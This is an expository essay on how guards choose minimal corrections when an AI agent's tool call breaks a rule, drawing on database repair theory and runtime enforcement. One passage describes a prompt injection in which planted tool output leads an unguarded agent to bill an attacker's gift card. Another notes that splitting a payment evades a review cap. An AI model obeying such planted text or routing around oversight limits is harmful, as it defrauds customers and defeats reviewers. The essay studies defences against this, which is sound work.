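# Choosing the minimal correction when an agent's action violates a constraint

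## What is a violating action, and what does it mean to repair it?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that operates other software to carry out tasks such as booking rooms, changing orders, and paying bills. Rules limit what it may do. When an agent proposes an action that breaks a rule, there is often more than one way to correct it. The agent can drop the action, change a value in it, or split it into several smaller actions.

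Database researchers have studied a closely related problem since 1999. When data break the rules they are supposed to obey, researchers call a corrected version a *repair*, which is roughly the result of the smallest change that makes every rule hold. Their theory is about stored records such as salaries and supplier lists. Applying it to a payment that an agent is about to make requires inference, and the theory only partly fits.

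### Agents, principals and guards

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, and an agent may have several. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says Claude's principals include Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the people who use those products.

An agent acts by calling *tools*, which are functions in other programs. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, which are values such as the payee, amount and source account of a payment. A call is only a proposal until it runs, so other software can intervene first. A *constraint* is a checkable rule that an action, or the state it leads to, must satisfy. A *guard* is a program that tests each proposed call against the constraints before the call runs.

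Guards can be as simple as the ones in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which are small Python functions that check a call's arguments and the contents of the database. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate guard in *LEANGUARD*. They wrote its rules in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that the guard's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules. In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange an item, and an attacker has planted text in a tool's output telling the agent to bill the price difference to the attacker's gift card. An unguarded agent does so without asking the customer. The guard blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the customer's account. The agent then asks the customer, and the guard allows the reissued call.

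An agent can violate a constraint without an attacker's involvement. Sankar and colleagues ran five compact language models through a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Their guard stopped 1,702 tool calls, some of which had more than one fault. In 572 calls, the agent lacked authority, for instance because the customer had not agreed to a change or the record belonged to someone else. In 551, the call did not fit the agent's tools, nearly always because a telecom agent was trying to operate the customer's own device. The agent made 411 calls too early, mostly before it had confirmed the customer's identity or read the relevant record. Outright prohibitions ruled out 313 calls, such as those to cancel a non-refundable ticket.

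These faults differ widely in how far they can be corrected. A premature call becomes acceptable once the missing step has happened, but changing the arguments of a refund call won't make a non-refundable ticket refundable.

A guard may simply report that the call did not run. The system in *MENTOR* (2026) also shows the agent the passage of the manual that the call violated and suggests a call to make instead, so somebody has to decide which call to suggest.

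### The caterer's invoice

Suppose the principal tells an agent, "Pay the caterer's $12,000 invoice," and a constraint limits any single payment to $10,000. The agent proposes one payment of $12,000, and the guard blocks it.

To bring database theory to bear, one first has to write the payment as data. Wijsen, in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*, describes a database as a finite set of facts of the form *R*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ), where *R* names a table and the constants *c*₁ to *c*ₙ fill the columns of one row. A tool call has the same shape. Let the tool's name stand for the table and its arguments for the columns, and the blocked proposal becomes a single row, Pay(caterer, 12000). The constraint becomes a condition on every row of that table:

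for all *p* and *a*: if Pay(*p*, *a*), then *a* ≤ 10000.

A plan is then several rows, in several tables if it uses several tools. Because a set has no order and no duplicates, a plan to pay the caterer $6,000 twice would become a single payment unless another column, such as a step number, distinguishes the rows. Constraints about sequence ("look up the booking before cancelling it") also need that column.

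The agent has at least three ways of satisfying the cap.

| Correction | Rows in the corrected plan | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing | none | The whole $12,000 is still owing |
| Pay $10,000 | Pay(caterer, 10000) | $2,000 is still owing |
| Pay $7,000 and $5,000 | Pay(caterer, 7000), Pay(caterer, 5000) | Nothing is owing, but if the cap exists so that someone reviews large payments, nobody has reviewed this one |

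All three obey the constraint to the letter. Which of them counts as a repair depends on how one measures the change.

### The definition of 1999

Database systems normally protect their constraints by cancelling any update that would break one, as Chomicki notes in *Consistent Query Answering*. A guard that blocks a call does much the same. But cancelling doesn't help when the violation is already in the data, which can easily happen when someone combines two sources that are each consistent on their own. Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999) introduced repairs in *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* to work out what one can still learn from such a database.

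The same three researchers restate the definition in *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases*. Let *r* be the original database, seen as a set of rows, and let *IC* be the set of integrity constraints, the database term for rules that the data must satisfy. For any other database *r*′ with the same tables and the same stock of possible values, the symmetric difference

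*r* Δ *r*′ = (*r* \ *r*′) ∪ (*r*′ \ *r*)

collects the rows that appear in exactly one of the two. It is the list of changes: the rows deleted from *r* plus the rows added to it. Then *r*′ is a repair of *r* if

1. *r*′ ⊨ *IC*, that is, *r*′ satisfies every constraint; and
2. *r* Δ *r*′ is minimal under set inclusion: no *r*″ that satisfies *IC* has a difference *r* Δ *r*″ that is a proper subset of *r* Δ *r*′.

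The second condition rules out needless changes, so a result is not a repair if some of its changes alone would have satisfied the constraints. The condition does not require the fewest changes overall, so the same database can have one repair with two changes and another with five.

Their example is a salary table in which each name should have one salary. V. Smith appears twice, with 5,000 and with 8,000, while P. Jones has 3,000 and M. Stone 7,000. Deleting either of Smith's rows gives a repair, so there are two repairs. Deleting both rows also satisfies the rule, but it isn't a repair because one deletion is enough. Jones earns 3,000 in both repairs. The definition was meant to identify answers like this, which hold in every repair and are therefore safe to use whichever repair is right.

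Repairs can also add rows. If every payment must have an approval on file and one does not, one repair deletes the payment and another inserts the approval. The two are equally valid mathematically, but not for an agent, because an approval that the agent wrote itself would be worthless. The guard built by Sankar and colleagues therefore ignores any assertion by the agent that the customer has agreed, and accepts only confirmations that arrive through a trusted channel.

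ten Cate, Halpert and Kolaitis (2018), in *Exchange-Repairs*, call repairs by symmetric difference the most widely used kind, so it is worth seeing what this measure does with the caterer. Any plan that respects the cap must lack the $12,000 row. Every correction therefore includes that deletion. Paying nothing consists of that deletion alone, whereas paying $10,000 adds a new row on top of it and the split payment adds two. Both of their differences properly contain the difference for paying nothing, and so both fail the second condition. Paying nothing is the only repair.

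This follows from the type of constraint in the example. Wijsen points out that when constraints only forbid certain rows or combinations of rows, every symmetric-difference repair consists only of deletions. A spending cap is such a constraint, so the standard definition, read literally, selects the correction that pays the caterer least. The other two corrections can be candidates only if a small change is defined differently, for instance as changing one value in a row and keeping the rest of the row.

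Recent work on guards uses "repair" more loosely. Sankar and colleagues built a program that searches for a repair when a guard blocks a call. It tries a finite list of alternative arguments and returns one that the guard would allow, provided the edit passes a separate test for preserving the user's intent. Their formula doesn't require the edit to be minimal and relies on the intent test to limit the change. Because the search can vary only the arguments, it might reduce a $12,000 payment to $10,000 but could never replace it with two payments.

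The set-inclusion measure came to databases from the study of action. Chomicki traces the 1999 definition to the semantics in Winslett's *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (1988). In Winslett's example, a robot servant named Tyro moves things around Aunt Agatha's living room at her request. If she wants the television on the floor, it ends up on the floor, the fixed rules of the room still hold (two objects cannot share a ventilation duct), and as little else as possible changes. The request is always fulfilled, and other things change if the rules require it. Winslett assumed that a request never contradicts the fixed rules, and treated the action as undefined if it did. The caterer's invoice is a case of such a contradiction, and there the rule stays in place and the request has to change.

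### Where actions differ from data

A row in a salary table is true or false. If the table lists two salaries for V. Smith, at least one is presumably wrong, and a repair is a guess about which. A proposed $12,000 payment to a caterer can violate a rule without anything about it being false. The caterer is owed exactly that amount, and the only problem is that the rule doesn't permit paying it in that form. How good a correction is depends on how much of the action's purpose it preserves, but the row Pay(caterer, 12000) doesn't record that purpose.

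Rows can also belong together in ways that no constraint records. ten Cate and colleagues give an example from data exchange, the copying of data from one format into another. A source row assigns Peter a task in the software department, and the copying program turns it into two rows, one listing his department and one listing his task. Another source row puts him in the executive department. A repair that enforces one department per person can delete the software department row and keep the software task. The result satisfies every constraint, but it ignores that the deleted row and the task row came from the same source row. A repair can damage an agent's plan in the same way. If the plan is to hire a marquee and pay a driver to fetch it, a repair that deletes only the hire still sends the driver to collect it.

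A database repair is usually hypothetical, so one can compute it, query it and discard it without changing the original data. Payments and emails can't be discarded this way once they are sent. Eiter, Mascardi and Subrahmanian met this difficulty in *Error-Tolerant Agents*, an early work on software agents written long before such agents ran on language models. Their agents share data with other programs, so an outside update can leave an agent in a state that violates its integrity constraints. The developer supplies a library of repair actions and a function that scores states, and the agent searches for a sequence of repair actions that leads to the best state satisfying the constraints (several may tie). Meanwhile, it keeps answering requests that the damage does not affect. One ready-made strategy is to roll back to the last consistent state, but Eiter and colleagues warn that this works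 only if the agent's actions are reversible. An agent that has sent a fax, for example, probably can't recall it.

Their method cleans up a state after something has gone wrong, whereas a guard intervenes before the action runs. Intervening earlier can determine whether the task succeeds. *Reason Less, Verify More* describes a case in which the blocked action would have silently corrupted the data and made the task unrecoverable. Irreversibility also affects the choice of correction. If two payments go out one after the other, and the $7,000 arrives but the $5,000 fails, the principal has made a partial payment that nobody chose.

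An agent can often ask its principal which correction to make, whereas someone querying an inconsistent database may have no way to find out which entry is correct, particularly when, as Chomicki describes, the data come from independent sources that someone else controls. The agent's principal gave the instruction and can say whether paying $10,000 today would be enough. Sankar and colleagues build such questions into their guard, where a confirmation covers one exact proposal in one state of the database and works only once. Under a rule like that, a principal who has approved a single payment of $12,000 has not yet approved payments of $7,000 and $5,000, so a corrected action needs a new confirmation. Asking takes time, and the principal may be unavailable. The principal is also not always the person who set the cap. An employee can tell the agent which correction would suit the caterer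 best but still have no authority to lift the company's limit.

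## What makes a correction minimal, and how is it found?

Under the 1999 definition, the only repair of the caterer's invoice is to pay nothing, because the definition compares corrections by set inclusion. Other measures select other corrections from the same list. In *Model Repairing And Belief Change Operators*, Grimaldi and Pin Baque break a notion of repair into two parts: an ordering that ranks possible results by closeness to the original, and a set of admissible results. Changing either part can change which corrections count as repairs.

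### Four measures of change

Suppose an agent drafts four bookings for Room A on the same day. One is a workshop for 40 people from 9:00 to 17:00. The others are one-hour meetings at 9:00, 11:00 and 14:00, for five, five and six people. A constraint forbids overlapping bookings in one room, so the workshop clashes with all three meetings, which don't clash with each other.

By *set inclusion*, a correction is minimal if no smaller part of it would have been enough. Cancelling the workshop is minimal, and so is cancelling the three meetings, because any meeting that stayed would still clash with the workshop. Cancelling the workshop and one meeting is not minimal, since the meeting could have stayed.

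Counting the deleted rows distinguishes the two corrections. Cancelling the workshop deletes one row and cancelling the meetings deletes three, so only the first is smallest by count. *Complexity of Consistent Query Answering in Databases* (Lopatenko and Bertossi, 2016) gives a similar abstract example, in which one row conflicts with two others. Deleting the one row and deleting the other two are both minimal by inclusion, and the resulting repairs have no row in common, so no row is certain to survive. Only deleting the one row is smallest by count, so under that measure the other two are certain to survive. Every repair that is smallest by count is also minimal by inclusion, so counting can only shorten the list of candidates.

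One can also keep all the rows and minimise the *number of values changed*. Moving the workshop to Room B changes one value. Starting it at 15:00, after the last meeting ends, also changes one value, but it cuts the workshop from eight hours to two, which probably makes it useless.

The fourth measure is a *weighted cost*, in which some changes count for more than others. Livshits, Kimelfeld and Roy (2017), in *Computing Optimal Repairs for Functional Dependencies*, give each row *i* of a table *T* a weight *w*(*i*). If *S* is what remains after deletions, and *U* is a version of *T* with changed values, the costs are

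dist(*S*, *T*) = Σ *w*(*i*), summed over the rows that *S* lacks;

dist(*U*, *T*) = Σ *w*(*i*) · *H*(*T*[*i*], *U*[*i*]), summed over all rows,

where *H* is the number of columns in which the old and new versions of a row differ. With every weight set to 1, these formulas simply count deleted rows and changed values. If the weight of a booking is the number of people attending, the bookings compare as follows.

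| Correction | Minimal by set inclusion? | Rows deleted | Values changed | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the workshop | Yes | 1 | – | 40 |
| Cancel the three meetings | Yes | 3 | – | 16 |
| Move the workshop to Room B | No | – | 1 | 40 |
| Start the workshop at 15:00 | No | – | 1 | 40 |
| Move the three meetings to Room B | No | – | 3 | 16 |

Disturbing the workshop is the smaller correction if every booking counts equally, but disturbing the meetings is smaller if bookings are weighted by attendance. Lopatenko and Bertossi suggest that the right measure may depend on the application. Here it depends on whether the principal cares more about how many bookings or how many people are affected.

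### How far a value moves

Counting changed values treats a workshop that starts five minutes late the same as one that starts six hours late. For numbers, a natural remedy is to measure how far each value moves. Bertossi, Bravo and colleagues, in *Complexity and Approximation of Fixing Numerical Attributes in Databases Under Integrity Constraints*, add up the squared differences between old and new values, weighted by column.

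One of their examples is a table of network traffic. Links of type 0 can carry at most 1,000 units and links of type 1 at most 1,500, but the table lists a type 0 link carrying 1,100. One fix lowers the flow to 1,000 and another relabels the link as type 1. With a weight of 0.00001 on flow and 1 on type, lowering the flow is a change of size 100² × 0.00001 = 0.1 and relabelling is a change of size 1, so lowering the flow is the smaller fix. If both weights were 1, the sizes would be 10,000 and 1, and relabelling would be smaller. Somebody has to choose the weights, and in this example that choice determines which fix is minimal.

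Another example shows that a purely numerical measure can ignore whether a value should be changed at all. A shop bars customers under 18 from paying more than 25 for an item or spending more than 50 in the store. A 15-year-old has spent 52, including purchases at 27 and 26, and a 16-year-old has spent 51. Lowering all four amounts to the limits gives a total squared change of 2² + 1² + 2² + 1² = 10. Raising the 15-year-old's age to 18 and lowering the 16-year-old's total to 50 also gives 3² + 1² = 10. The two fixes tie, and counting changed values would favour the false age, because that fix changes two values instead of four. In a census table, a wrong age may well be the error, but an agent that altered a customer's age to get an order past an age check would be falsifying a record. Bertossi and colleagues let the designer declare some columns rigid, so that no fix may change them. For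 tool calls, that list of columns probably matters more than the distance formula.

Many arguments of a tool call are not numbers. *Repairing Databases over Metric Spaces with Coincidence Constraints* (Kaminsky, Kimelfeld and colleagues, 2024) allows the distance between values to be any *metric*, meaning a distance that is symmetric, is zero only between identical values, and is never shortened by going through a third value. Travel time between places can serve as a metric, as can the number of characters in which two codes of equal length differ. The size of a repair is calculated by multiplying the distance each changed value moves by the weight of its cell, then adding the results.

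Kaminsky and colleagues apply two metrics to the same faulty patient numbers in a vaccination registry. If every change counts the same, the best repair makes four changes, with a weighted total of 4.2. If changes are weighted by how many digits they alter, that repair's total rises to 7.5, because it alters two or three digits in some numbers. The best repair is then a different one, which makes five one-digit changes and totals 5.3. The digit-based metric makes sense if the errors came from misread handwriting, but it would be a poor fit for an agent choosing a payee, because account numbers that differ in one digit can belong to strangers.

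A repair with a low total can also include one very large move. Kaminsky and colleagues therefore consider a limit on how far any single value may move, such as a rule that no appointment shifts by more than a day. For numbers, the best repair under such a limit can be found in time polynomial in the size of the data. For arbitrary metrics, even deciding whether any repair respects the limit is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

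### Why doing nothing wins by default

Every correction that moves a room booking in the table fails the test of set inclusion, for the same reason that the smaller payments to the caterer failed it. Replacing a row means deleting it and adding one or more others, and the deletion alone is a smaller change. So whenever the plan satisfies the constraints without the blocked row, no replacement for that row is a repair under the 1999 definition, whether it changes some of the row's values or splits the row into several.

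It doesn't matter how close the replacement is to the original. If the cap on payments were $11,999, paying the caterer $11,999 would still rank below paying nothing.

Counting changed rows gives the same result, because paying nothing changes one row, paying $10,000 changes two (one removed and one added), and paying $7,000 and $5,000 changes three. The weighted measure of Livshits and colleagues gives value changes less weight, counting one altered value the same as deleting the whole row. Deletion still never counts for more, because any set of value changes that satisfies the rules can be replaced by deleting every row it touches, and each of those rows had at least one changed value. Livshits and colleagues proved this for functional dependencies, which are rules of the form "rows that agree in these columns must also agree in that one". The same argument covers spending caps and bans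 on overlapping bookings, because deleting rows can never break a rule that only forbids things.

Database researchers ran into this problem early. Bertossi and colleagues point out that under the 1999 definition of a repair, the only way to repair their traffic table is to delete the measurement, although lowering it from 1,100 to 1,000 may make more sense. Flesca, Furfaro and Parisi, in *Consistent query answers on numerical databases under aggregate constraints*, describe a company's cash budget scanned from paper. The receipts are 100 and 120, but the scanned total is 250. Changing the total to 220 makes both the sum and the budget's net cash inflow come out right. Flesca and colleagues allow only changes to values, because deleting or adding a row would imply that the scanner had invented or skipped a line, which they consider unrealistic.

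Banning deletions suits scanned documents, where every row corresponds to a line on the page, but not agents in general, because sometimes the right correction is to do nothing. For example, if a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket and deletions are banned, the search would look for some other refund call that the rules permit. It is better to allow deletion and state what the action has to achieve.

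### Requiring the invoice to be paid in full

For the caterer, the extra requirement is that the amounts in the plan add up to the bill:

Σ *a* over all rows Pay(caterer, *a*) = 12000.

Paying nothing now violates a constraint, and so does paying $10,000, so every remaining correction is a split. The argument for doing nothing no longer applies, because it assumed the plan was acceptable without the blocked row.

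*A Logic-Based Framework for Database Repairs* (Fröhlich, Meier and colleagues, 2023) formalizes such requirements. It adds *hard queries* to the usual constraints. These are questions about the data whose answers every repair must preserve. In the paper's warehouse example, a row for 4 units of potatoes and a row for 6 units of cabbage wrongly share an ID, and a third row lists 7 units of carrots. Deleting either of the clashing rows is a repair by inclusion, but deleting the potatoes is the smaller change when measured in units. If a hard query requires the warehouse to hold at least as many units as before, neither deletion is enough on its own, because the repair must also make up the missing units elsewhere. The caterer's requirement works the same way, but with dollars instead of units.

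Many splits are now minimal under set inclusion. Three payments of $4,000 are minimal because removing any one would leave part of the bill unpaid. Twelve payments of $1,000 are minimal for the same reason, provided that a step number distinguishes identical payments. Counting changed rows favors splits with fewer payments, since two payments change three rows and twelve change thirteen. But the 4,001 ways to split the bill into two whole-dollar payments, from $10,000 and $2,000 to $6,000 twice, all tie on this count.

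Changing values alone cannot meet the requirement, because the number of rows stays fixed and a single payment cannot equal $12,000 and stay within the $10,000 cap. In a smaller example from Bertossi and colleagues, each value may be at most 1 and the values must add up to 10, so a table with fewer than ten rows cannot be fixed by changing values. In general, the number of payments must be at least the bill divided by the cap, rounded up, so a $35,000 invoice would need at least four.

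Sometimes no correction exists. If the caterer's bank accepted only one payment per invoice, no correction would satisfy the cap, the bank's rule and the requirement together. Fröhlich and colleagues observe that when a repair must preserve certain answers, a consistent set of constraints no longer guarantees that one exists, so its existence becomes a separate question. Finding that no repair exists is useful for an agent because it shows that somebody has to relax a rule or accept less than full payment.

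Totals can also make the search much harder. Bertossi and colleagues proved that when constraints may involve sums, including sums of products of columns, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a repair exists. Flesca and colleagues study linear constraints, which add up values multiplied by fixed numbers, as a bill or a budget does. They proved that if any repair exists for these constraints, one exists whose size is polynomial in the size of the database, so a search can be guaranteed to end.

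Since the blocked call doesn't record its own purpose, the requirement has to come from somewhere else.

### Finding the cheapest deletions

When the constraints only forbid rows or combinations of rows, finding a smallest correction by deletion is a graph problem that can be solved in four steps.

1. List the conflicts, which are the smallest sets of rows that together violate a constraint.
2. Draw a point for each row and a line between any two rows that conflict.
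3. Choose a set of rows, as cheap as possible, that touches every line, and delete it. Graph theorists call such a set a *vertex cover*.
4. If the method used in step 3 does not guarantee the cheapest set, put back any row that can return without causing a violation.

The room bookings form a star, with the workshop in the middle and a line to each of the three meetings it conflicts with. Deleting either the workshop or all three meetings removes every conflict. Lopatenko and Bertossi describe repairs in terms of the rows that remain. A repair that is minimal by inclusion leaves a conflict-free set to which no other row can be added without a conflict, and a repair that is minimal by count leaves a conflict-free set of the largest possible size.

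A conflict can also involve one row, or more than two. A payment that exceeds the cap by itself is a conflict of one, so it must be removed regardless of the other payments. Under a daily limit of $15,000, payments of $7,000, $6,000 and $5,000 are a conflict of three, because together they exceed the limit but any two of them fit within it. In the drawing, the line then becomes a loop around three points, which makes the drawing a *hypergraph*. The task is still to remove at least one row from every conflict while changing as little as possible.

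Finding a minimum-weight vertex cover is NP-hard, but Livshits and colleagues note that a method of Bar-Yehuda and Even easily gets within a factor of two of the minimum. The method goes through the lines one at a time and subtracts the smaller of the two rows' remaining weights from both. When a row's weight reaches zero, it deletes the row and skips its other lines. Each subtraction removes the same amount from both rows, and any solution must include at least that amount from one of them, so the deleted rows' total weight is at most twice the minimum.

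When bookings are weighted by attendance, the workshop's weight falls from 40 to 35, then 30, then 24, as each meeting's weight in turn drops to zero. The method cancels the meetings, which have a total weight of 16, and in this case that is the optimum. If every booking has weight 1, the first line reduces both the workshop and the 9:00 meeting to zero. The method cancels both, one more booking than necessary, and step 4 then restores the meeting.

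This procedure only chooses what to remove. It would correctly identify the $12,000 payment as the row to remove, but it can't propose payments of $7,000 and $5,000 in its place. The lines in the graph represent only rules that forbid things, so the graph leaves out the requirement that the bill be paid, and a separate search has to construct the replacement.

### When an exact answer is cheap

Finding a minimal correction is hard on general graphs, but it may not be on the graphs that particular rules produce. Livshits and colleagues worked out exactly which sets of functional dependencies allow a fast, exact solution when the corrections are deletions.

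| Row | City | Facility | Floor | Room | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | HQ | 3 | 322 | 2 |
| 2 | Madrid | HQ | 30 | 322 | 1 |
| 3 | Madrid | HQ | 1 | 122 | 1 |
| 4 | London | Lab1 | 3 | B35 | 2 |

Under the rules, each facility is in one city (facility → city) and each room in a facility is on one floor (facility, room → floor). Row 1 therefore conflicts with both row 2 and row 3.

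The algorithm simplifies the rules in three ways until none are left. If every rule has a column in common on its left side, rows that differ in that column can never conflict, so the algorithm splits the table by that column and handles each part separately. If a rule requires all rows to agree on some column, the algorithm solves the problem once for each value in that column and keeps the heaviest result. The third way is for two columns, or sets of columns, that determine each other, as when each driver has one van and each van has one driver. If every rule has one of the two on its left side, the algorithm treats the task as a matching problem and pairs drivers with vans so that the rows kept have the greatest total weight, which standard methods can do quickly.

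In the office table, both rules have the facility on the left, so the algorithm handles the HQ and Lab1 rows separately. Lab1 has one row and needs no repair. Within HQ, all rows must now agree on the city. Choosing Paris keeps row 1, which has weight 2. Choosing Madrid keeps rows 2 and 3, which list different rooms and so don't conflict, with a total weight of 2. Either choice deletes rows with a total weight of 2, the minimum possible, so the algorithm can return either one.

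Livshits and colleagues proved that every set of rules falls into one of two cases. If this algorithm's simplifications eliminate all the rules, it finds a minimum deletion in polynomial time. If some rules can't be eliminated, the problem is APX-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a deletion within some constant factor of the minimum, but unless P = NP, none can guarantee a factor below a certain threshold. A short calculation on the rules, without the data, shows which case applies.

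Even very simple rules can make the minimal correction hard to find. Suppose a table of purchases must list one price for each product and one email address for each buyer. The two rules share no columns, but both apply to every row, so deleting a row to fix a price also removes a record of an email address. Miao, Cai and colleagues (2020) made this limit more precise in *The Computation of Optimal Subset Repairs*, showing that in the hard cases it is usually NP-hard to guarantee a result within a factor of 17/16 of the minimum, or about 6 per cent above it.

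### Changing values instead of deleting rows

For the office table, the smallest change of values also has size 2. It replaces "HQ" in row 1 with "F01", a facility that appears nowhere in the table, so the row no longer conflicts with any other. A more natural correction would keep row 1, change row 2 to floor 3 in Paris, and change row 3 to Paris, but it has size 3.

This trick of inventing a value is behind a general result. Livshits and colleagues proved that

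cheapest deletion ≤ cheapest update ≤ *m* × cheapest deletion,

where *m* is the smallest number of columns that includes at least one from the left side of every rule. (The upper bound requires that no rule force a whole column to agree.) The lower bound is the argument from earlier, that one can always delete the touched rows instead. For the upper bound, take the rows that the cheapest deletion would remove, keep them, and overwrite those *m* columns with values that occur nowhere else. The rows then match nothing, so they can no longer break a rule. In the office table *m* is 1, because the facility is on the left of both rules, so the two costs have to be equal.

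Only the lower bound carries over safely to tool calls. An invented facility code may be harmless as a placeholder during data cleaning, but an invented payee or booking reference makes the call fail or, worse, go through to the wrong party. When the search is limited to real values, the smallest update can be much larger than the bound, or may not exist.

The two problems can also differ in difficulty. In the purchases table, finding the fewest deletions is hard, but finding the fewest value changes is easy because the price and email columns can be corrected independently. For years it was unclear which other sets of rules make the value-change problem easy. *Optimal Repairs for Unary Functional Dependencies* (Kimelfeld and Livshits, 2026) settled the question for *unary* rules, which have a single column on the left. The rules are first grouped so that those with connected columns are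 together. Finding the fewest value changes takes polynomial time if, in every group, either all rules have the same column on the left or the group consists of two columns that determine each other. Otherwise, the problem is NP-hard.

Kimelfeld and Livshits's proofs also replace two earlier arguments that turned out to be flawed. One, in the 2017 paper by Livshits, Kimelfeld and Roy, concerned two columns that determine each other and also determine a third. The new proof shows that the update problem is NP-hard under these rules, although the matching method solves the deletion problem quickly. So either problem can be hard when the other is easy.

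The list of easy cases is short and does not include ordinary rules. Suppose a delivery plan assigns each order to one warehouse and each driver to one warehouse. Every row links an order to a driver, so orders and drivers connected through a chain of rows must all use the same warehouse. If the plan mentions three warehouses, some links have to change, and choosing the fewest is at least as hard as cutting the fewest connections in a network to separate three given points, a known NP-hard problem. Kimelfeld and Livshits use that problem in their proof. Their classification also holds when changes to some cells are weighted more heavily than changes to others. The full classification is still open for rules with several columns on the left.

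### One call or a whole plan

All these hardness results describe how the work grows with the number of rows while the rules stay fixed. A single tool call is one row. If it has four arguments with ten plausible alternatives each, there are 40 ways to change one argument and 600 ways to change two, so a program can try them all, starting with single changes. The first permitted call it finds changes the fewest values possible. Sankar and colleagues' guard does this kind of search over a finite list of alternative arguments. Numerical arguments under simple limits need even less work, because the closest permitted value is the limit itself, such as 1,000 for the overloaded link or $10,000 for the caterer. For a single call, the computation is therefore trivial, and the only difficulty is choosing how to measure the size of a change.

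The minimal correction can be harder to find for a long plan. Twenty actions have about a million subsets, which a computer can check one by one, but sixty have about 10¹⁸, which is too many. In practice the conflict graph makes the problem much smaller, because actions without conflicts can stay and groups of actions with no lines between them can be handled separately. Few agents' plans are likely to be as large and interconnected as the databases in this literature, and if one is, the factor-of-two method still works as long as each conflict is between two actions.

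Whether the guard checks the plan as a whole or one call at a time probably matters more. Lopatenko and Bertossi study the second situation, in which a consistent database receives one update after another. If a new row conflicts with two existing rows that agree with each other, the repair that deletes the fewest rows drops the new one. If it conflicts with only one, dropping either row is equally small. When the rules only forbid things, dropping the newest action always restores consistency with a single deletion, so a guard that blocks each offending call always makes a smallest correction at that moment.

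These small corrections can add up to a larger one than necessary. Suppose the agent books the workshop first and then proposes the three meetings. The guard blocks each meeting as it arrives, so three meetings are cancelled when cancelling the workshop would have been enough. Weights make the order matter even more once actions have run. Kaminsky and colleagues give an infinite weight to cells they fully trust, and a payment that has already gone out should get one too, because no correction can remove it. If the agent submits its whole plan for checking before running any of it, the smaller corrections remain available.

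## When should the action be dropped?

Dropping an action is the easiest correction for a guard, because the guard doesn't have to work out a replacement. For rules that only forbid things, it is also the only correction that meets the 1999 definition. But the principal may still need the result the action was meant to produce, and carrying out the rest of the plan without that step can be worse than abandoning the whole plan.

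### What a guard can do to a sequence

Database theory treats a plan as a set of rows, but a guard often receives actions one at a time and has to decide on each before the next arrives. Computer security researchers study such guards and call this *runtime enforcement*. The actions in their work come from an untrusted program, but the guard sits in the same place, between the program and everything the program can affect.

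Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* works out which rules a guard can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. His guards can only stop the program just before it would violate a rule. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Edit Automata* (2003) studies guards that can also alter the sequence of actions. It models each guard as an *automaton*, a machine that, in state *q*, reads the next action *a* and moves to a new state.

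- A *truncation automaton* can only halt the program. Its function δ(*a*, *q*) gives the next state if the action is allowed, and where δ has no value, the program stops.
- A *suppression automaton* can also remove an action and let the program continue. A second function, ω(*a*, *q*), has the value + for actions that go through and − for actions that the automaton removes.
- An *insertion automaton* can halt the program or add actions. Its function γ(*a*, *q*) lists the actions to carry out before the automaton considers *a* again.
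- An *edit automaton* can do all of these things.

In one example, a program acquires a resource, uses it twice and releases it, but the operators have just tightened the rule to allow only one use. The program must still release the resource at the end.

| Guard | What happens |
|---|---|
| Truncation | Acquire, use, halt. The program never releases the resource |
| Suppression | Acquire, use, release. The guard removes the second use |
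| Insertion | Acquire, use, release. The guard adds the release itself, then halts the program |
| Edit | Either of the last two |

Truncation prevents the extra use but breaks the other half of the rule.

A guard that blocks a tool call and lets the agent carry on is a suppression automaton in these terms. Lowering a payment to the cap or splitting it requires an edit automaton, because the guard removes the original call and inserts one or more different ones. No guard can insert certain actions, such as those that Ligatti and colleagues mention, which need a password or a secret key. A guard also can't supply a customer's consent, though it can request it.

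### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues require two things of a guard. *Soundness* means that whatever the guard lets through obeys the rule. *Transparency* means that if a sequence already obeyed the rule, the guard preserves its meaning. Let σ be the sequence that the program proposes and σ′ the sequence that comes out of the guard, and let *P*(σ) mean that σ obeys the rule. Then for every σ,

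1. *P*(σ′); and
2. if *P*(σ), then σ′ ≅ σ.

The sign ≅ stands for an equivalence that depends on the system. Opening two files in either order might count as equivalent, for example.

A guard can soundly enforce any prohibition by blocking every action. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) describes two guards for a server that must answer each request before accepting another on the same port. One removes every request on the ports that the rule covers, while the other removes a request only if an earlier one is still waiting for its answer. Both prevent violations, but the first would also cut off a server that had never broken the rule.

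Transparency excludes that guard, but it doesn't restrict how a guard corrects a sequence that breaks the rule, because condition 2 applies only if *P*(σ) holds. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime*, give the example of a rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program opens and closes several files correctly, then opens one more and never closes it. The guard could close that file, or remove the opening and everything the program did with the file afterwards. It could also delete all the earlier, correct uses of files, or add actions unrelated to anything the program did. Both conditions hold in each case, as long as the resulting sequence is valid.

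Two guards can therefore treat every valid sequence alike and still correct the same invalid one differently. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found such a pair in the work of Ligatti and colleagues, who had given a general method for building an edit automaton for any rule and had also drawn one for a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. Bielova and Massacci tried to prove that the method produces the automaton in the drawing, and failed. One invalid sequence in this market is a customer taking one apple without paying, browsing, then paying for two apples and taking them.

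| Guard | What comes out |
|---|---|
| The automaton as drawn | A warning, then take two, pay for two |
| The automaton built by the recipe | Nothing |
| What Bielova and Massacci expected from the description in English | A warning, then browse, pay for two, take two |

No unpaid apple leaves the market in any of these cases. But the recipe also discards an honest purchase of two apples because of what happened before it.

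By definition, a repair makes no needless changes. This implies a strict form of transparency, since the smallest change to data that already satisfy the rules is no change. When data break the rules, every part of the change must be necessary. Removing the unpaid apple is enough to satisfy the market's rule, so the purchase of two apples has to stay.

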